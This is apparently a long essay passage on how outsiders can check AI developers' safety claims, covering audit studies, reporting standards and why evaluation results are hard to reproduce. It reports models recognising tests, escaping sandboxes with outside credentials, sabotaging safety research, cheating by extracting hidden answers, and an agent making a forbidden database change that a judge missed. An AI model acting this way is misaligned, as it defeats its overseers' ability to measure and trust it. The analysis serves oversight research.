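DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery of Volkswagen's software to a 2014 analysis by researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. The analysis raised questions about the cars' emissions in ordinary use, rather than under test conditions. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it with measuring equipment on board. Regulators investigated, and EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests to find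 such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over cheating on emissions tests and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of billions for compensation and buying back cars. Even a modest chance of a loss that large should have been enough to deter it. Perhaps the people responsible thought they were very unlikely to be caught, or didn't expect to bear the loss themselves. They would have been right about the chance for about six years. The same problem arises with AI, since some models can recognise when they are being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did.

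### Vehicle safety: self-certification with recalls behind it

US regulators have less control over a car's safety before sale than over its emissions. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, carmakers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, including those for brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, whereas in the European Union a government authority has to.

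NHTSA checks afterwards, by buying some new vehicles from dealers and sending them to laboratories for testing. If a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the fault for free, so L grows with sales. A repair that costs $100 per car comes to $100 million for a model that sold a million.

Others besides NHTSA can check a car's safety. The standards are public, so rivals can buy the car and test it against them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. Crashes on the road also produce police reports, insurance claims and lawsuits. Some of this evidence reaches the public whether or not the manufacturer cooperates.

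The system has lasted for about six decades, but it can be very slow. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its employees had known of problems with the switch for around a decade. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. That was very little for a company of that size, and the repairs and lawsuits cost far more. The case shows how long a manufacturer can know more than its regulator, although General Motors had concealed a defect rather than falsely certified that a car met a standard.

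Recalls are a reasonable safeguard when a fault causes many separate accidents, because the early accidents can reveal the fault before most of the harm occurs. They would be a poor safeguard against an AI model that could cause a single very large disaster.

### Federal software: attestations that nobody checked

In *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development* (September 2022), the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain at least a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. Agencies could demand an outside assessment for critical software, and producers could submit one in place of their own statement.

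The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the standard form in March 2024. *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the signature of the chief executive or an employee authorised to bind the company. The signer attested that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed certain practices, such as multi-factor login on the systems where it builds software and automated checks for vulnerabilities. A wilfully false answer could be a crime. One form could cover the entire company, and an attestation for a product also applied to its future versions until the company gave notice that its practices had changed.

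Unlike most AI system cards, this form has a named signatory and a criminal penalty. But customers can't see a company's internal practices by using its software. And because good practices don't prevent every flaw, a customer who finds one can't conclude that the signer lied.

In January 2025, Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), acknowledged that some suppliers had committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. It instructed CISA to check every attestation for completeness and compare a sample with supporting records. The National Cyber Director would publish the results with the suppliers' names and could refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

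These checks would have raised *p*, but the next administration deleted them within five months through the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes this order as removing the attestation requirement altogether. However, OMB's 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, stayed in force until OMB rescinded it and its 2023 update, M-23-16, on 23 January 2026.

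OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) made the form optional for agencies. OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that the policy distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

"Unproven" seems fair, but the government had itself cancelled the sample checks that could have provided some proof. "Burdensome" is harder to judge. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, which isn't much for a company that sells to the government. That estimate leaves out the cost of adopting the practices, which could be large for a company that didn't already follow them. Avoiding that cost would also be the main temptation to sign the form without adopting the practices.

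### Why some schemes held up better

Who ran the test mattered less than one might expect. Carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles, and that system has lasted. Volkswagen's diesels broke the law despite having a government certificate. Energy Star improved even though manufacturers continued to do some of the testing.

It mattered more whether someone outside the supplier's control could test the product as sold. NHTSA tests cars bought from dealers, and DOE planned to test Energy Star products bought in shops. A customer who connects a test app to a certified login service comes close to this kind of testing. But the test procedures are public, so a supplier could still build a product that detects the test and changes its behaviour to pass, as Volkswagen did. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cars because ordinary driving didn't match the pattern their software was written to detect.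 Outsiders had nothing to test in the federal software attestations, because the claims were about the company's conduct, which a customer couldn't measure.

Heavy penalties didn't make up for a low chance of exposure. Energy Star and the software form both carried the threat of criminal prosecution, but neither had a reliable way to identify false declarations. However, this comparison can include only deceptions that someone exposed, so a scheme may look honest either because its participants are honest or because its checks are poor.

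The average chance of exposure, *p*, can also be misleading when a declaration contains many claims. Suppose outsiders can check one in five claims in an AI developer's safety report and catch half of the false ones among those. The average *p* is then 10%. But the developer knows which claims outsiders can check. For those claims *p* is 50%, and for the rest it is close to zero unless an employee speaks up.

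## How much of a developer's published safety report can outsiders check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. A reader could validate 21% of the claims, or about 13, using only the information released with each one.

Chaudhury asked whether a reader can check a claim on paper by tracing it back through the conclusion, the score and the test to a particular version of the model. Even with a complete trail, a rerun might give a different score, but a reader needs the trail to know which test to rerun and on which version.

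### Counting the claims that hold up

Chaudhury scored each claim on a rubric with six fields. Claims failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test protocol, or readers had no access to the context of the evaluation. Developers could fix the first two problems by writing more carefully. The third is harder to fix because it may involve private test questions or a model that outsiders can't use.

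The 21% is a rough estimate from an audit that Chaudhury presents as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 33%. Some of the claims are about performance and reliability, so the figure isn't for safety claims alone.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule reported safety claims separately, rating 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford University.

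| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule estimates that 33.5% to 42.8% of all claims are well supported. This range is almost exactly what one gets by treating the 412 claims as independent, but they come from only 92 documents. Claims in the same document probably share its strengths and weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is likely larger. The sample is also weaker evidence about frontier developers than its size suggests, because anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face, and HELM's reports aren't developers' accounts of their own tests.

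The two studies measure different things, since a developer can support a claim with a full table of results and still leave readers unable to verify it because the test questions are private. Both studies appear in the 2026 listings of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each has a single author who chose the scale, and another rater might well set the cutoffs differently. I wouldn't use either figure to rank developers, but it seems likely that readers can fully check only a minority of claims, and that safety claims do worse than average.

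Counts like Chaudhury's also leave out whatever a developer doesn't mention, so a developer that publishes nothing would have no unverifiable claims counted against it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about tests for dangerous abilities by late 2025. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI named their tests and gave at least some of the method. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of Llama 4 but didn't disclose their scope or method. The institute found no description of such tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported testing whether their models could do AI research autonomously.

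### One claim, from task to conclusion

Readers can follow most of the reasoning behind one claim in Anthropic's latest system card. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic concluded that the model remains below the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns existing weapons.

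*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes some of the card's main evidence. Anthropic gave participants two scientific scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths, with 16 participants in each. They worked with the model and submitted reports, which graders scored. The scenarios were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. If so, a reader has to accept that performance in the scenarios predicts performance in weapons work.

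The results also depend on the configuration tested. Anthropic disclosed that teams had significant operational problems, which came partly from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model's ability. The scores might have been higher with a smoother set-up. This weakness favours Anthropic, which deserves credit for disclosing it. An outsider would need access to Mythos to repeat the exercise. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

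No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model's help isn't enough to produce a workable plan. But graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Most participants (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. These estimates and opinions are weaker evidence than watching a second group attempt the task unaided.

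It is unclear whether 30 working days or a 5 for feasibility would have crossed the CB-2 threshold, and thezvi asks for clarity about which higher number would have. The published reasoning is mostly qualitative. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic explained that the model still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and that these limited its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also updates the threshold for novel weapons, so "below CB-2" may not mean quite the same thing in a card from June as in one from November.

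Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2, though he calls such assessments "a function of vibes". I think this is about as far as readers can get from the published report. The evidence makes the conclusion plausible, but readers couldn't have predicted it from the scores and can't tell which scores would have led to a different conclusion.

A numerical threshold helps only if outsiders can also check the measurement. Anthropic does refer to a number for AI research. In September it reported that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the corresponding conclusion about Mythos 5.2. A few days before the November release, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3.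 The estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. It includes values both below and above two, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. But readers can at least see what the disagreement is about, which they can't do for CB-2.

The same release has much clearer numbers for another claim. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If every model faced the same scenarios, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios, too small to mean much. The fall from Mythos 5.1's 21% is far too large to be chance.

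However, both versions of the new model more often voiced suspicions of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A reader can therefore accept the 3.1% figure and still doubt that it predicts the model's behaviour well when the model doesn't suspect a test.

Evidence matters most for claims that let a developer do less, so a claim that a model has crossed a threshold needs less checking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both of its new models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Falsely reporting this might bring OpenAI some publicity, but it would also commit the company to stronger safeguards.

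### Regressions under a reassuring headline

A developer can publish every relevant figure and still mislead readers through emphasis. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made this charge against Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

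Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed the documents without testing the models. For a time, including when the analysis was published, outsiders could check only the documents. The analysis explains that a US export control directive had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic had responded by shutting them down worldwide.

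The reviewers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods or large computing budgets. Others used configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic disclosed more than either rival about how its models compared with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

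The sharpest criticism concerns safety regressions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as actively working against attempts to evaluate its own behaviour. Anthropic included AISI's findings in its card. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and the model was worse at handling self-harm risks. The reviewers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

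This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but readers should treat the factor of seven with care because Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response than a rise from 10% to 70%. The reviewers could make the complaint only because Anthropic had published AISI's findings. If critics treat a buried regression as harshly as an omitted one, developers will have less reason to publish regressions.

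Some later cards put bad news nearer the top. In the executive summary of its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any it had evaluated in agent tests without its additional safeguards. In the summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It isn't clear whether outside criticism influenced this.

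The CAISS review also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Without that notice, published scores are harder to check, because an outsider who gets a lower score can't easily tell whether the published score was wrong or the safeguard was on.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records ordinary mistakes that outsiders would probably have struggled to notice, since they hadn't seen the runs. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected several figures that had named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the reported setting at which Fable had performed best on one benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". A dated list of corrections like this is a small version of the permanent history that IBM's researchers wanted in FactSheets, and it takes almost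 no work to keep.

### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

One remedy is to agree in advance on what a report should contain. STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers published in 2025 after consulting experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, does this for benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Its first version has 28 items:

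| Part of the report | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 items) | The ability and threat that the test is about; which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9 items) | The number of questions; their type and the scoring method; how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
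| Elicitation (3 items) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any adaptations; the elicitation techniques in enough detail |
| Performance (3 items) | Representative scores, such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Comparison (5 items) | With a human baseline: who took part, how they scored and how the developer drew out their best performance. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
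| Interpretation (5 items) | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what evidence would have changed it; predictions of near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; any notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 normally apply to any one test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, choosing companies whose reports were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did so for at most 11 of 23 items on any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro for at most 5 of 19.

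Developers could easily add much of the missing information by following each other's example. For 16 of the 23 STREAM items, at least one of the three reports gave at least part of the information required. None of the reports satisfied the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic for that last item in November 2026, about a different kind of test.

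A missing detail can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments that asked for a single correct answer to each question. This looks like no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who saw only the first result would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

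Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on these tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, most readers would judge the risk very differently if they were told that the model was about as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than the previous Gemini.

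Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or difficult planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed. If even that is too risky, a developer can show the full details to an independent party, which then states publicly that the test followed good practice. Reed and colleagues counted an item as met if the developer withheld details for security reasons but provided such a statement.

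Two of the paper's three authors usually scored each test separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. The companies' safety teams could comment before the results were final. The scorers were not neutral, though, because all three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Three reports from one season are also weak evidence of current practice, and the authors have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

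STREAM may be most useful for making omissions visible, which leaves less room for the silence Dye described. If readers expect every report to give the number of runs, a developer that did ten sets of runs but reports only one must either leave an obvious gap or give a false or evasive number. A developer could still define "run" narrowly or classify the other nine sets as debugging.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks and excludes studies that measure how much a model helps people. It probably wouldn't apply to Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise, although most of its questions would be just as useful there. It also rates how well a developer describes a test, not the quality of the test itself.

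### Audit cards and who did the testing

Most of STREAM is about the test. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus more on the circumstances around it. They propose that every report on an evaluation should cover six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access to the model, time, computing and money they had
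- how they were chosen and who paid them, which the paper calls integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can do this in a separate document or in an existing system card.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. On each topic, a report got 0 for leaving it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

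Readers need both most when evaluators report finding nothing dangerous. Every report by the outside evaluators METR, AISI and Apollo Research scored 0 for integrity, and the only three reports that scored above 0 came from developers.

Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so knowing the developer didn't help readers much in predicting how much context a document would give. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report covers a topic, so a developer that explained why nobody had reviewed its work would get full marks for review.

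Newer proposals aim to standardise reporting on more than dangerous abilities. *EvalCards* (2025) groups its requirements under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. For example, it calls for developers to report which languages they tested, because a claim to support many languages doesn't show which ones were tested.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, adds signals to published scores. One shows whether the result came from the developer or an independent party. Another flags missing settings that an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the harness used to test agents. A third gives the share of 28 documentation fields that the evaluator filled in. Readers could then see how much is missing from a report, but not whether the details it contains are true.

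## Why are frontier test results hard to reproduce?

Even if a developer fills in every field of a reporting standard such as STREAM fully and truthfully, an outsider who follows the protocol exactly may be unable to run the test or may get a different score. A different score wouldn't show that the developer had lied, because it could have several innocent causes.

### The tested model may not be the public one

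Developers run many safety tests before release, on checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that are never sold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes SecureBio's tests of two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship, and of a "railfree" version, which apparently lacks the model's trained refusals. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for these tests, which is sensible because refusals and filters would hide what the model knows. But some of SecureBio's highest scores came from the railfree version, which customers can't use. When the card came out, most customers couldn't use Sol either, because OpenAI had limited it to a small group of trusted partners.

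Released models also change. OpenAI takes its comparison figures for older models from recent snapshots, so they may differ from those in its earlier cards. It also revises its policies, graders and datasets, and warns that scores from outside a given table generally aren't comparable with those in it. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content in real use. By June 2026 it had changed its forecasting method so much that it couldn't fairly check those forecasts against what happened, and an outsider would have even less chance of doing so.

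### Secret questions

Developers keep many test questions secret to prevent contamination and misuse. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. Another OpenAI test has 156 questions based on 52 laboratory protocols that aren't available online.

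An outsider can write similar questions but may get quite a different score. The difference can be large, as on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. The organisers publish 25 of the games and hold others back for official scoring. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. It scored 13.3% on the public games with the same harness. An outsider who correctly ran the test with only the public games would therefore have got a score about 70% higher than the official one.

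### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both sets used the same model and games but different harnesses. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and approximate cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

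| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

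Astra's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other. It scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

The main difference is what the model can remember. OpenAI had examined this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary (a technique called compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

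OpenAI has a commercial interest in settings that raise its scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all developers' models under the same minimal conditions. It now publishes both results, clearly labelled, which is reasonable because they measure different things. In a test for a dangerous ability, the higher score would usually matter more, since a capable attacker would choose the better harness. A developer that published only the lower score, 62.7%, would report a real result but greatly understate what its model could do.

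The two kinds of score are also easy to mix up. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

Less visible settings can also affect scores. *Evaluation Cards* collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 202 of them omitted the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The scores that three organisations reported for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

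Even a full record of a test's settings doesn't guarantee that a rerun will be the same test. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran a small open model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, including the same number of examples and no randomness in the model's choice of words. Each package still scored something different. One, for example, scored the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed set of answers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official HELM results with local reruns. For one benchmark, the same HELM recipe selected different test items. For another, the official records contained empty answers, which scored zero, but the model produced real answers in the local rerun.

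### The cost of a rerun

The 12 scores in the Astra table cost about $360,000 in total. A university group might be able to afford one, but probably not enough repetitions to measure how much the score varies.

Tests of safeguards can cost far more. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost over $1.4 million. If an outsider finds nothing with a hundredth of that budget, the search provides only very weak support for OpenAI's results.

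It is also hard to say what budget would be enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite evidence that AI agents' performance in cybersecurity rises log-linearly with the amount of text they may process, so each tenfold increase in this budget adds a similar number of points to the score. A developer and an outsider could both run the test correctly, stop at different budgets, and disagree about how dangerous the model is.

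### Random outputs and unreliable graders

An outsider who has the same model, questions, harness and budget can still get a different score from run to run. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same set-up. The test measures how well models use software tools, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the model's outputs and the AI grader's verdicts can vary between runs.

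The range is larger than the typical difference between two runs because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 23 scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 18.9 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Two runs would then differ by 5 or 6 points on average, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

A consistent grader can also be wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes in which an AI agent could change an airline's or a shop's database. An AI judge read each transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. When it judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one, and the judge agreed with that scoring in only 56.2% of episodes, compared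 with about 50% for a coin toss.

The judge missed some serious failures. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and the conversation ended politely, so the judge passed the episode. Human reviewers labelled 120 of the episodes and found 11 with a forbidden change like this. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when Im gave it the policy document. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have, though the rule had the advantage of using the benchmark's information about when to expect a change. An outsider who reran this test with the same judge would probably have repeated its mistakes.

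Developers can also retire the AI models used to grade tests. *CARE-MH* (2026) replaced retired graders with newer models from the same families and used them to rescore a set of chatbots' answers about mental health. The newer graders consistently gave the same answers lower scores.

### Does 3 of 60 contradict 0 of 60?

The earlier example, in which a developer reports 0 successes in 60 attempts, shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. We assume for now that the attempts are independent and that an outsider has copied everything else.

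The earlier calculation gave the chance of 60 straight failures for a given success rate, *p*. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A developer that reports 0 of 60 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 5%.

Now suppose the outsider gets 3 successes in 60. This looks like a contradiction, but a standard method for small counts, Fisher's exact test, gives a different answer. There are 3 successes among 120 attempts in all. If the developer and the outsider were sampling from the same success rate, the chance that all three would fall in the outsider's half is:

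(60 × 59 × 58) / (120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 12%

An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.24. A gap this large would arise by luck about one time in four, so the outsider hasn't refuted the developer's report. With 60 attempts each, the outsider would need 6 successes to bring the *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

But the outsider has refuted the stronger claim that the model can't do the task, which readers may have taken from the report. One genuine success is enough to refute it. The outsider's result alone is compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 14%.

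Separating a true rate of 0% from a true rate of 5% would take many more attempts. If each side made 120 attempts, and one got 0 successes and the other got 6, the *p*-value would be about 0.03. However, a model with a 5% success rate would produce fewer than 6 successes in 120 attempts nearly half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each side needs about 160 attempts. Separating 0% from 1% takes nearly 800 attempts each.

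An outsider can't make up for a developer's small test by running a larger one. Even if a million outside attempts established a success rate of exactly 5%, a developer that made only 60 attempts would have had a 4.6% chance of seeing no successes, so it could plausibly say it had been lucky. A developer that wants others to be able to check its claim therefore has to make enough attempts itself.

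These numbers are also optimistic, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. If the model either always or never solves a given task, 20 attempts at each of three tasks carry about as much information as three attempts.

OpenAI uses Fisher's test in the GPT-5.6 card to compare how often Sol and GPT-5.5 produce disallowed content. It counts a difference as significant at the 10% level and discloses that it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, so up to one comparison in ten may look significant by chance. One of the significant changes was a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. An outsider would need around 185,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small at the same significance level.

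### Three time horizons from the same runs

Sometimes people agree about what a model did and still give it very different scores. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

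METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.
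- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model can do. But a model that breaks into its own test may be showing an ability that matters for safety, and it still gets marked as failing. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an outsider who changed the wording slightly might get different figures.

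Scoring rules can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On OpenAI's 60 unpublished questions about biological threats, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% when they counted as right ones. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 80%. OpenAI publishes the higher score to avoid underestimating the model. A less cautious developer could count refusals as wrong and report that its model was well below the threshold.

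### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model in several ways whether a transcript came from a test.

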